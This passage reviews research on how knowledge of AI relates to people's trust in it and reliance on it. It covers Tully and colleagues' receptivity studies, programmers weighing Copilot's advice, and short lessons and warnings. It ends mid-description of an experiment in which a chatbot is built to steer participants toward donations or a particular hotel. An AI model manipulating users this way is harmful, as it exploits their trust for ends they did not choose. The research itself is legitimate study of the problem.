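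The farmers lived near Sellafield, a large nuclear site, and many suspected it was the real source of the caesium. Scientists had a good way to check, because the ratio of two forms of caesium was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older material from Sellafield. They said the samples pointed to Chernobyl, but many farmers still didn't believe them. When the interviewers asked why, farmers talked about a fire at Sellafield in 1957 and the secrecy around it. Wynne at first thought they were failing to answer the question, then realised they meant that people who had misled them before might be doing so again.

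Wynne concludes that people judge scientific claims by whether the scientists make predictions that come true, listen to others who know the subject and admit mistakes, and by whom they work for. Overconfidence was especially damaging to the scientists' credibility. "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" a farmers' union representative told the interviewers.

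One can accept this whole story and still doubt Wynne's interpretation. He holds that trust derives from social identity, and that the farmers felt the scientists were threatening theirs. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, questioned whether the case shows that much. The farmers had seen the forecasts fail, and anyone might stop believing a forecaster after that. They were also partly right about the source of the caesium. Officials later conceded that only about half of it had come from Chernobyl, and that the rest came from sources such as weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The sociologists Collins and Evans re-examined the case using a theory that separates expertise from political rights. On such a view, the scientists should have listened to the farmers about sheep because the farmers were experts on sheep, which gives no general reason to prefer public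 opinion to scientific opinion.

Drummond and Fischhoff's surveys give some idea of how much institutions matter compared with knowledge, which a single case can't show. On all six issues, people with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its findings. For GM food, one step up a three-point confidence scale was associated with about 55% higher odds of giving the answer that fitted the scientific evidence, roughly the same increase as for five more correct answers on an eleven-point science quiz. The surveys can't show whether trust leads people to accept findings or the other way round.

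Most people cannot inspect a large language model, so they have even more reason than the farmers to judge it by the organisations behind it.

The second prediction is that people's trust in AI will correlate more strongly with their trust in the companies that make it and the authorities that regulate it than with their knowledge of AI.

Trust of this kind can be reasonable and still leave people poorly calibrated. A company's honesty is a good reason to believe the error rate it reports for its product, but it doesn't help anyone tell which of the product's answers are wrong. In signal detection terms, such trust would change response bias (c) but not discrimination (d′).

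Wynne's interviews also give a reason to be careful with surveys of trust. Many farmers had relatives or neighbours who worked at Sellafield, and these farmers kept their doubts out of media interviews. Wynne thinks an attitude survey could easily have recorded the farmers as "don't knows".

### Confidence that outruns skill

In 2017, 501 American adults rated their opposition to GM food and their understanding of it, each on a seven-point scale, and then took a science quiz. The strongest opponents rated their understanding highest but scored lowest on the quiz. Each extra point of opposition went with a self-rating 0.26 points higher and a quiz score 1.35 points lower, on a quiz with a 90-point range. In France and Germany, strong opponents also rated their own knowledge higher, but their lower quiz scores could have been due to chance. Among 499 Americans who answered the same questions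 about climate change, neither pattern was clear.

This shows that people can be confident without knowing much, but since nobody had taught them anything, it doesn't show that learning makes them confident. *Overconfidence among beginners* (Sanchez and Dunning, 2018) comes closer to testing whether it does. In four of its six studies, people learned by practice to make uncertain judgements, such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect guides, and participants found out after every case whether they had been right (Dunning, 2022, *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple*).

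The beginners were not overconfident at the start. After a few cases they had formed theories about how to tell the diseases apart, many of them wrong, and their confidence rose much faster than their accuracy. Further cases exposed the errors. Confidence then levelled off for a while as performance slowly improved, before starting to rise again. The two remaining studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy. Self-ratings rose sharply among young adults, while actual knowledge grew slowly and steadily throughout adulthood.

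Sceptics object to much of the research on overconfidence on statistical grounds. Silicon Canals, a technology news site, summarises a 2020 paper in which Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski argue that two facts explain much of the finding that poor performers overrate themselves. Most people rate themselves above average, and self-ratings match test scores only loosely. People who do very badly on a test will therefore tend to rate themselves closer to the average than they scored, and will look overconfident even if they have no special lack of insight.

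The objection is sound, but it has less force here. A loose match between ratings and scores can make the relationship between them look weaker, but it can't explain why self-rated understanding of GM food rises as scores fall. It also can't easily explain why beginners' confidence grows faster than their accuracy as they practise. A better reason for doubt is that the beginners in these experiments had to work out the rules for themselves. A teacher can correct a bad theory early, and a lesson about how AI fails might make students more modest.

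Without such correction, a short lesson on AI could do harm. A student who has learned only that language models invent references may conclude that she can spot the invented ones.

The third prediction is that a short lesson on AI will raise people's confidence in their own judgement of AI output more than it raises their ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. With long practice, their confidence will match their ability more closely.

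To test this, researchers need to measure both d′ and how well people think they did.

### Values and interests

People can also agree on every relevant fact and still want different things. This is the easiest way to understand the earlier finding that Britons who understood more science were less favourable to research on human embryos.

Drummond and Fischhoff's data on stem cell research, which can involve embryos, fit it too. Among 985 Americans, science quiz scores had no clear link with support for government funding of the research. Conservatives and religious fundamentalists were less supportive than others with the same scores. But political and religious differences were wider among people who scored higher, so the lack of an overall link is partly due to opposite tendencies averaging out. The survey question also combined whether the research was worthwhile with whether the government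 should pay for it, and someone might admire the research but oppose the spending.

*Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* describes science literacy as only one of several influences on public attitudes to such issues. Wynne (2008), replying to his critics, went further and asked whether these disputes are about knowledge and expertise at all, or about people's concerns and what an issue means to them.

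It is easy to overuse this explanation, because almost any disagreement can pass for a clash of values. Opposition to GM food, for example, often rests on a question of fact, which is whether the food is safe. In a 2018 online survey of 537 Americans, 73% of those who gave a reason for their concern about GM food chose food safety or health, and the strongest opponents were especially likely to do so. More knowledge could change people's minds about safety, whereas genetics lessons would not address the moral or environmental objections that many people assume opponents have. This may be one reason why the GM lessons that McPhetres and colleagues tested worked as well as they did.

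Interests don't reliably predict attitudes either. Many of the Cumbrian farmers suspected that some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, even though long-standing contamination from there would have been worse for their business than fallout from Chernobyl.

Some disagreements about AI would remain however much people were taught about it. A manager and a clerk may agree that an AI system processes invoices with 98% accuracy but disagree about adopting it, because the manager would save money and the clerk would lose her job. Two teachers may agree on how accurately an AI system marks essays but disagree about using it, because one of them thinks pupils deserve a human reader.

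The fourth prediction is that people who know more about AI will agree more with each other about what it can do, but no more than others do about whether to use it where values or interests conflict.

Prediction 1 is about political groups that disagree over how risky or reliable AI is. Prediction 4 concerns a different kind of disagreement and would hold even if those groups agreed completely on AI's risks and reliability.

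### Where AI differs from science

Research on science attitudes is an imperfect guide to AI literacy, mainly because of a difference that gives teaching a better chance of working. An AI system's answer about a date or a drug dose is either right or wrong, whereas there is no correct amount of enthusiasm for science. Group values also have little to do with whether a treaty dates from 1648 or 1658. The incentives differ too from those that Kahan and colleagues describe. Being wrong about climate change has almost no personal consequences for a voter, but a user who accepts a wrong drug dose may be seriously harmed, and so has good reason to care about accuracy. The experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues is also encouraging, because relevant skill helped people find the right answer even when it was politically unwelcome.

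That skill was numeracy, though, and the task was to read numbers. The result suggests that teaching people to check a particular kind of output will help them with that kind. It gives less support to general lessons on how AI works. The 9-point bias also remained at every skill level, so people will probably still be too ready to accept AI answers that suit their politics.

Feedback gives AI literacy teaching another advantage. Someone who is wrong about nuclear power may never find out, whereas a programmer who runs AI-written code often learns within seconds whether it works. With enough feedback, people can learn a tool's strengths and weaknesses from how it has performed, even if they know little about how it was built.

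But people learn slowly from feedback, and they learn least about the most reliable tools. If an AI system is right 90% of the time, about one user in three will see no errors in the first ten answers. If it is right 98% of the time, about four in five will see none, and a user would need to check about 150 answers to expect three errors. Few people check that many, and those who check only the answers that look suspicious will miss the convincing mistakes. The beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's experiments had complete feedback on every case and still became overconfident. A lesson with a handful of examples may therefore end when students' confidence most exceeds their skill.

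AI changes quickly, which makes it harder to teach than science. Schools have taught for decades that electrons are smaller than atoms, but a lesson about what AI does badly can be out of date within a year or two. The right level of caution also changes. In the earlier example, the AI was right 80% of the time, accepting a wrong answer was four times as harmful as rejecting a right one, and the best cut-off for a user with a d′ of 1.0 was a c of 0. If a new version is right 95% of the time and her d′ stays the same, the best cut-off falls to about −1.6. If she keeps her old cut-off, she will reject many answers that she should accept.

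Feedback can correct this only for people who keep using the tool. If they trust it too much, they will eventually run into its mistakes, but people who distrust it and have stopped using it will not notice that it has improved.

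## Do people who know more about AI trust it more or less?

Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, asked four groups, including business students and users of the social network X, and between 64% and 74% of each group predicted this. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

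Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies and mostly found the opposite. But other researchers have found that computing students came to trust an AI assistant more as they learned about it, and that people who had read about AI handed more decisions to it.

Much of this disagreement comes from differences in how studies measure trust and knowledge. Researchers have measured trust by what people believe AI can do, whether they want to use it, and whether they accept its advice, and one person can be high on one of these and low on another. Researchers have also measured knowledge in different ways, using both test scores and self-ratings.

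### Higher scores, less wish to use AI

Tully and colleagues studied receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI themselves and to have it used around them. They measured knowledge with two objective tests. One had 25 questions on topics such as where companies use algorithms and how AI works. For the other, the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT wrote questions on each of Long and Magerko's seventeen competencies, and the researchers kept one per competency.

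Their first study looked at countries instead of people. It compared an index of AI talent from Tortoise Media, a news organisation, with a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. The table gives the correlations implied by the published test statistics of the first six studies.

| Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with AI knowledge |
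|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four statements, such as that AI products make life easier | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Readiness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 Americans, a representative sample | Preference for AI over a human in five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the same four statements | −0.07 |
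| 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human in 26 tasks | −0.19 |

All six correlations between AI knowledge and receptivity to AI are negative, whereas people who know more about science are slightly more favourable to it. But the correlations among individuals are modest. Even at −0.32, the person who knows more about AI is also more receptive to it in about 40 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people.

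The largest correlation, the one with the talent index, is the least informative. The index counts people with AI job titles, online programming activity and AI coursework, so it measures a country's specialists better than its general public. Rich countries have more of these specialists and also differ from poorer countries in many other ways. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for income, schooling and life expectancy, the coefficient shrank by 40%.

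Careless answers may also have inflated the links found across individuals. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test. In the study of past use, they would also look like a relatively heavy user of AI, because the average answer was only about 1.8 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (weekly). Among the undergraduates, 42% failed a check that they were reading the instructions, and those who failed tended to score lower on the AI test. However, Tully and colleagues screened out inattentive people in the later studies, and the undergraduate result held when they excluded inattentive students, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

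### More capable but less magical

In the study of 1,000 online participants, people who scored higher rated AI as slightly more capable of tasks such as writing a news article or driving a car (a correlation of about +0.15). They were also less afraid of its effects on humanity. In a follow-up to the study of 26 tasks, people who knew more considered it more ethical to use AI for those tasks.

Among the same people, greater knowledge of AI went with slightly more confidence that a system would be right but slightly less interest in AI products. Whether knowledge appears to go with more or less trust therefore depends on which of these a researcher measures. This partly supports the earlier prediction that knowledge would make people agree more about what AI can do but not about whether to use it. It isn't a full test, because Tully and colleagues compared average ratings and did not measure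 how much well-informed people agreed with each other.

Tully and colleagues argue that people who think AI less capable are keener to use it because it seems magical to them. When a program writes a love poem, someone who doesn't know how it works may think it has something like feelings and be awed. Someone who knows that it reproduces patterns from its training text can admire the poem without being awed.

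In the representative American sample, people with lower scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and those who agreed with these statements were more willing to have AI do the five tasks. In a statistical model, this sense of magic accounted for between a tenth and a third of the link between knowledge and receptivity. In the study of 1,000 online participants, the link was much weaker, and feelings of magic and awe together could account for nearly all of it.

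Such models can't prove that a sense of magic makes people receptive, because they assume it. A person who already enjoys using AI may simply agree with any enthusiastic description of it.

### Tasks where the link weakens or reverses

If the explanation is right, knowledge should matter differently for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities. The 26 tasks in the largest study included predicting how funny a joke is, recommending a romantic partner, and hiring and firing employees. A separate group rated how much each task depended on data rather than feeling and intuition. The difference in preference for AI between people with high and low scores was smaller for tasks rated as more dependent on data.

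The seventh study tested this more directly, with 1,006 members of a consumer panel. Tully and colleagues wrote ten pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair came from the same field, but only one seemed to need human qualities. In journalism, for example, that task was writing an opinionated editorial, and the other was checking facts and sources. Each participant saw only the ten tasks that seemed to need human qualities or only the ten that did not, and rated on a seven-point scale whether they would prefer a human or an AI to make the key decision.

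People who scored higher on the AI test had a weaker preference for AI on tasks that seemed to need human qualities, such as writing an editorial, and a stronger one on other tasks, such as checking facts. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a preference for AI about 0.35 points lower on the first kind of task and about 0.24 points higher on the second.

The same coefficients show that, among people one standard deviation above average in knowledge, the preference for AI was about 1.7 points higher for the less human tasks. Among people one standard deviation below average, it was only about 0.6 points higher. Lee and See would call this a difference in resolution, meaning that better-informed people's attitudes varied more with the task.

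Calibrated trust requires finer distinctions, but they help only if they match what AI does well. Participants in this study saw no AI output, and Tully and colleagues did not check whether AI was better at the tasks for which well-informed people preferred it. Language models now write fluent editorials, but they can still get a source wrong when checking facts. A person who prefers AI for whatever sounds like computation is following a stereotype about machines that is accurate for only some tools.

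### What self-ratings do to such results

Many studies of AI literacy would not have detected the negative link, because they ask people to rate their own knowledge. *Development and validation of a short AI literacy test* notes that such ratings correlate only weakly with objective tests.

*A Bayesian meta-analysis of the association between AI literacy and self-efficacy* (Wan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 36 studies with a total of 25,251 university students. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can succeed at something, such as using AI, passing their courses or starting a business. Its overall correlation with AI literacy was about 0.50, which is large for this kind of research.

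| Measure of AI literacy | Number of studies | Correlation with self-efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Established AI literacy scales, mostly self-rated | 21 | 0.52 |
| Indirect indicators, such as perceived exposure to AI | 11 | 0.51 |
| Self-ratings that researchers wrote or combined themselves | 3 | 0.71 |
| Objective test | 1 | 0.14 |

Literacy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in self-efficacy at a correlation of 0.50, but about 2% at 0.14. The gap probably exists because students who agree that they can use AI well are answering nearly the same question whether it is labeled "literacy" or "self-efficacy", so the higher correlation partly measures how consistently they describe themselves.

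Only one study in the comparison used an objective test, and the 36 results varied far more than chance would explain. The correlation of 0.71 is also hard to interpret. Wan and colleagues give exactly the same estimate and interval for the three studies of creative self-efficacy, which suggests that both estimates come from the same three studies. Either the home-made questionnaires or the focus on creativity could have raised the correlation.

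Self-ratings are a weak measure of knowledge in surveys that compare people's knowledge of AI with their trust in it. A person who enjoys using a chatbot may rate both her own knowledge and the chatbot highly, even if she knows little about how it works. Self-ratings of science knowledge had the same problem in the survey by Sturgis and colleagues.

In Tully and colleagues' study of past AI use among 401 online workers, people who described themselves as more ready to adopt new technology reported using AI more (a correlation of 0.17), while people who scored higher on the AI test reported using it less (−0.28). High scorers also tended to describe themselves as ready for new technology. A researcher who had used this readiness as a measure of AI literacy would have concluded that more literate people use AI more.

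Studies of students who learn about an AI tool also find more trust. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants (2025)* followed advanced computer science students as they learned about and used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code. On average, some aspects of their trust rose, both right after they first used it and after longer use, although they doubted that it could reliably handle a large body of code. Learning how Copilot worked or seeing what it could do could have raised their trust. The rise may have been warranted if they had underestimated Copilot at first.

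### Knowledge and taking AI's advice

Studies also conflict on whether people who know more about AI are more likely to accept a particular answer from it, which is different from wanting to use it. The protocol for *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, a study of programmers, cites several examples. In a 2023 experiment by Pinski and others, people who had read instructions about AI delegated 14 percentage points more of their decisions to it, yet said they were less likely to use AI in future. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and others, clinicians who called themselves unfamiliar with AI were seven times as likely as those who knew it well to choose the treatment an AI recommended.

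One explanation in the protocol is that experiments differ in how often the AI is wrong. In Pinski's experiment, the AI's help improved people's performance on average, and there was little sign of bad advice. People who understand the system have reason to accept more of its advice when nearly all of it is good, and less when much of it is bad. Greater knowledge could therefore go with more reliance in one experiment and less in another, even if people judged well in both.

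The relationship between AI knowledge and trust may also not be linear. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. They were interested in how soldiers might use such advice. Drawing on Sanchez and Dunning's work on overconfident beginners, they predicted that people with no background in AI would be wary of it, people with a little would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would fall in between.

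The results followed this curve. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice, people with somewhat more showed automation bias, and reliance levelled off among those with the most. If this pattern holds generally, a study of people who know almost nothing about AI will find that those who know more rely on it more, and a study of better-informed people may find the opposite. A single correlation, such as those in Tully and colleagues' studies, would not show the curve.

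The two sets of results conflict at the bottom of the scale, where Tully and colleagues found the greatest receptivity. Part of the difference may come from how Horowitz and Kahn define background. They combine knowledge with familiarity and experience, but a person can use AI every day and still fail a test on how it works. They also surveyed people before most had much practice with language models, and far fewer adults today have no experience of AI at all.

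Horowitz and Kahn interpret the levelling off as a sign that people with the most background rely on AI about as much as they should. That doesn't follow, because how much people rely on AI doesn't by itself show whether they followed the right suggestions.

### Programmers given good and bad code

In *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI*, Leffrang, Passlack and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that gave some people good advice and others bad advice on the same kind of task, so that reliance on each could be measured separately. Reviewers accepted the plan in January 2025, before data collection, according to the journal page *BISE's Registered Reports*, so the predictions could not be fitted to the results.

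The participants, American programmers, completed a measure of AI literacy by Weber and others, apparently the 16-question test in *Toward an Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Weber, Pinski and Baum, 2023). Each then did three short Python tasks. They wrote code, saw Copilot's code for the same task, and could revise their own. Afterwards they found out how well both versions had done on hidden tests.

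Copilot's code was good in the first and third tasks. In the second, one group received good code and the other received code that failed because it referred to columns that didn't exist in the data file. Copilot had no access to the file and had generated likely column names, such as "Industry" and "Sector".

Leffrang and colleagues measured how far each programmer followed the AI's advice with a ratio called the weight of advice. It is the amount she changed her code divided by the difference between her first version and the AI's. If Copilot's version is 40 characters away from hers and she changes 10, the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. The researchers averaged three versions of this ratio, based on characters, words and meaning.

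Programmers with higher AI literacy took less advice. The difference was greatest when the advice was bad, but they also took less of the good advice. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the 2026 journal version, reports a sample of 542 and a drop in advice-taking of about 3.5% for each standard deviation increase in literacy. It also reports that bad advice reduced advice-taking by only 5.6% in the task where it appeared, and by 9.4% in the next task, where the advice was good again. If these figures are right, many programmers noticed the error too late and then discounted good advice because of it.

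A general rise in scepticism could explain why the literate programmers cut back most on bad code, even if they were no better at telling good code from bad. In the earlier example, user B differed from user A only in being more sceptical, but accepted 25 percentage points fewer of the right answers and 40 points fewer of the wrong ones. The drop was larger for wrong answers because A had accepted nearly all the right answers with confidence and many of the wrong ones only narrowly.

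The experiment therefore shows that programmers with more AI literacy were more sceptical, but not whether they were better at telling good advice from bad. Weight of advice measures the degree of revision rather than acceptance or rejection, so it does not translate directly into H and F. Each programmer also saw at most one piece of bad advice, which is too few to measure how well any one of them could detect it. "Beneficial mistrust" is a fair description of the cases where the code was bad, but where it was good, the same mistrust could only have reduced the bonuses the programmers earned for working code.

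Scepticism alone can also do harm. In image-sorting experiments reported in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), people told to stay sceptical of an AI's advice did worse than people given neutral instructions.

The programmers' comments are some evidence that the more AI-literate ones understood more. According to OwnYourAI's summary, they more often explained the bad code by pointing out that the AI did not know the column names, while less literate programmers blamed its "poor habits in learning". The first explanation is a better diagnosis and suggests a useful check, comparing the column names with the file. But participants gave these explanations after seeing the test results, and it is easier to explain an error after being told about it than to notice it.

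### What correlations can't show

None of these results shows that teaching people about AI would change how much they trust it. Leffrang and colleagues varied the quality of the advice but not the programmers' literacy, and Tully and colleagues measured people's knowledge of AI but didn't teach them about it. People who know a lot about AI also differ from others in many other ways. Among the 401 online workers, scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. The negative link between AI knowledge and AI use remained after adjusting for quiz scores, but other differences may remain, such as how interesting people find their work or how much they enjoy writing.

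Adjusting for too many variables is also a problem. Leffrang and colleagues planned to compare programmers with equal programming skill, which makes sense because skilled programmers need less advice. They also planned to adjust for trust in AI, distrust of AI and general attitudes towards it. If AI-literate programmers take less advice because they trust AI less, comparing only people with equal trust removes part of the effect the study was meant to find. Their protocol includes a check of whether the results change without these adjustments.

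Trust can also be a result of using AI rather than a cause. *Relationships Between Trust, Compliance, and Performance for Novice Programmers* (Gardella, Bolton and Riggs, 2026) observed 27 beginners working with Copilot. It found no clear link between how much they trusted Copilot at the start and how many of its suggestions they followed, though a study this small could easily have missed one. Those who followed more suggestions did better, and those who did better trusted it more at the end. These results suggest that success with a tool may build trust whether or not the user understands it, so people who first use a tool for easy tasks may come to trust it more than those who first use it for hard ones.

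Using AI can also teach people about it. Tully and colleagues point out that this should make frequent users more knowledgeable, and so should work against the negative link they found. This makes their results more striking, but the results still don't show whether the knowledge or the attitude came first. The researchers warn that educating the public may make AI less appealing by making it seem less magical. But it is just as possible that people who never found AI magical were the ones who wanted to know how it worked.

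## Do short lessons and warnings improve calibration?

Randomised experiments can show whether a lesson or warning changes how people use AI. Most of the lessons tested this way have been short, ranging from a single sentence to about 15 minutes. A lesson that short would be easy to give to every chatbot user, so it would be very useful if it worked.

### A text about how ChatGPT works

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested such a text on students in their last year of school in Estonia. They invited 72 schools, of which ten took part, and analysed the answers of 36 students. All 36 read a short introduction to ChatGPT that described what it does well. Seventeen read only this introduction, while the other 19 also read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write a good prompt and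 what ChatGPT gets wrong. Screenshots showed it failing at simple logic and mistaking an Estonian statesman for an Olympic wrestler. The longer text also included a warning that ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes reading the longer text and 0.9 minutes reading the shorter one.

The students then tried eight puzzles from a mathematics competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer and reasoning, which were right for four puzzles and wrong for the other four. Students decided whether to use the answer, and those who declined chose from four alternatives. Some of the errors were visible to anyone who read the reasoning closely. In one puzzle about weighing objects, ChatGPT calculated that an object weighed minus 200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students accepted its answer.

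The table gives the average results for each group, with the measures of discrimination (d′) and response bias (c) that follow from them.

| | Shorter text (17 students) | Longer text (19 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| Good decisions | 62.5% | 57.2% |
| d′ | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| c | −0.51 | −0.15 |

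Over-reliance was 7 percentage points lower among students who read about ChatGPT's limits, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .236, one-sided). Their under-reliance was 18 points higher, which is harder to attribute to chance (p = .025). They were more sceptical of ChatGPT and, if anything, worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The simplest explanation for the rise in under-reliance is that the longer text made students warier of everything ChatGPT told them. Puppart and Aru found the rise hard to explain because a general aversion to ChatGPT should also have reduced over-reliance, but over-reliance did fall somewhat. If the text had only made students less willing to accept answers (moving c from −0.51 to −0.15) and had not changed their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (leaving d′ at 0.73), they would have accepted about 42% of the wrong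 answers and rejected about 30% of the right ones. Both actual rates were about 7 percentage points higher, a difference that can easily happen by chance in a group of 19.

The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the best c is then 0, so becoming warier moved these students in the right direction. If their d′ had stayed the same, they would have made slightly more good decisions, about 64%. But people seldom use a tool that is wrong that often. If students had treated an AI that is right 95% of the time in the same way, those who read the shorter text would have made good decisions in about 79% of cases, and those who read the longer one in about 63%.

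### What 36 students can establish

The experiment was too small to show whether the text changed discrimination. Each student saw only four wrong answers, so accepting one more raised that student's over-reliance by 25 percentage points. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. A similar but rougher calculation for d′ gives an interval from a fall of about 1.0 to a gain of about 0.3, so the text may have improved discrimination a little or worsened it a lot. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the longer text, which probably left that group with a higher proportion of careful readers than the other.

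Some of the other results fit the idea that students became more sceptical but no more discerning. Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking, and students who took longer to decide about wrong answers did accept fewer of them (a correlation of −0.41). But students who took longer over right answers also rejected more of those (0.35).

Rejecting a wrong answer also did little to help students find the right one. Students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then found the right solution 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four alternatives. The text sensibly advised students to ask ChatGPT again, ask for its reasoning and check facts elsewhere, but they had only screenshots and could not ask it new questions.

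The experiment is also a first test of the prediction that a short lesson raises people's confidence more than their ability. Students who read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, although not about its limitations. However, they were no more confident in their answers to the puzzles.

Four minutes of reading is also very little teaching, even compared with a two-hour school workshop.

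### Telling people to be sceptical

A warning can tell people to be careful without giving an explanation. Peters and Scharlau tested this kind of warning with 131 people in four experiments. Participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, or pictures into real photographs and AI-generated images. They did this alone in one session and with advice in another. They believed the advice came from an AI, but the researchers had made it up. Its accuracy started at about 90%, declined to 45%, and then returned to 90%.

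All participants heard that the AI was good at the task but could make errors. One group also heard that some errors would be obvious to humans, that intuition was useful for spotting the others, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The extra instruction had almost no effect. People who received it accepted 85.1% of right advice and 44.2% of wrong advice, while the others accepted 85.9% and 46.0%. From these rates, d′ is about 1.2 for both groups, and c is −0.45 for the cautioned group and −0.49 for the other. Peters and Scharlau themselves analysed how accurately people sorted the images. They found that the cautioned group gained slightly less from right advice, and that wrong advice misled both groups about equally. Peters told TRR 318, the research centre that ran the project, that the instruction "had hardly any impact" on how people used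 the advice. The comparison group had also heard that errors were possible, so the experiment tested only whether a stronger warning helps.

Participants noticed when the advice became worse. Their trust fell and stayed lower after the advice recovered, although they sorted the images as well as before. People who reported more trust gained more from correct advice (a correlation of 0.38) and lost more from incorrect advice (−0.39). We would expect this if trust ratings mostly reflect how readily people accept advice rather than how well they judge it.

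### Detailed warnings about health advice

Chatbots often display the line "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether people respond better to more detailed warnings. In a preregistered experiment, 500 American adults looked at five conversations in which a chatbot answered questions on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness. The comparison group saw only the usual line. The others first read a series of cards, each describing one risk and explaining what was wrong in an example from a conversation about health. The cards covered either the risks of language models in general or the risks of using them for health. Half of the versions also explained the features of language models that cause these risks, such as generating text from probabilities.

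The cards lowered trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.45 standard deviations. This puts the average reader of the cards at about the 33rd percentile of the comparison group. Cards about health lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than general ones did. Explaining the mechanisms lowered it by another 0.21 standard deviations, but that difference could be due to chance (p = .071).

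Contrary to another of Zhou and colleagues' predictions, the cards did not make people more confident in deciding when to use a language model. Average confidence was 3.85 among people who read the cards and 3.97 among those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People's written comments may explain this. Many concluded that they should be careful and check important information, but they rarely described what they would check or how. Some drew the wrong lesson from an example, including one person who thought it showed an AI retrieving a real patient's medical records.

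The effects also depended on what people already knew, which Zhou and colleagues measured with two objective questions about language models. In the comparison group, people who scored lowest trusted AI most and were most confident about when to use it. The cards lowered low scorers' trust more than high scorers', which narrowed the gap. After reading the cards, high scorers became more confident, while people who disliked effortful thinking became less confident. These results come from at least ten exploratory tests, and only the link between knowledge and confidence (p = .001) would remain significant after correcting for that many tests.

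Zhou and colleagues describe the cards as a way to correct excessive trust. Their experiment shows that the cards reduced trust, but not that trust had been excessive. Participants did not have to accept or reject any answers, and no health professional had checked the chatbot's answers in the five conversations. It is also unclear whether the high scorers' extra confidence came with better decisions.

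The cards affected some uses more than others. People who had read them leaned more towards ordinary web search for medical questions and for help living with a condition. For emotional companionship, people preferred the language model whether or not they had read the cards.

### Distrusting the source but believing the article

Lower trust in AI does not always weaken the influence of what it writes. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) tested inoculation, which means warning people about misleading information before they see it. They used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article supporting trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI can repeat human biases and make false claims. Afterwards,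 everyone rated their trust in AI-generated information and their agreement with seven statements about the theory.

In the first experiment, with 603 Americans, the warning lowered trust in AI but left the article's influence about the same. Neither ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, placed after the article, nor a passage praising AI clearly changed trust or agreement. Attributing the article to ChatGPT rather than a human author also made no clear difference.

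The second experiment, with 620 people, tested the warning on an article it was better suited to. The new article relied on invented experts and statistics, and the warning specifically mentioned that AI can invent both. The warning again lowered trust. It also reduced the article's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, though this reduction could still be due to chance (p = .071). A correction placed after the article, telling readers that fact-checkers had found some of its arguments misleading, reduced its influence by 0.36 standard deviations (p = .008). When people got both the warning and the correction, their views were not clearly different from those of people who had never read the article.

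The second warning may therefore have had a small effect, and the data do not show that it worked less well than the correction. But someone who knows that AI invents experts still can't tell from the text alone whether a particular professor exists, while someone who reads the correction learns that somebody else has already checked. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who had read the warning didn't know enough economics to find the flaws themselves.

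The people who read the warning saw only a misleading article. Even if they had rejected it, they might have rejected a sound article as well.

### Playing the part of a language model

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a more active lesson. Of 274 American adults, 141 spent about 15 minutes acting as a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and chose between two responses using a score that represented human preferences. Some exercises showed how models pick up stereotypes and use emotional appeals to persuade. The other 133 adults watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

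Everyone then talked with a chatbot that tried to influence them. It asked for a donation to the charity Save the Children, tried to get money without naming a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. People knew they would not lose real money.

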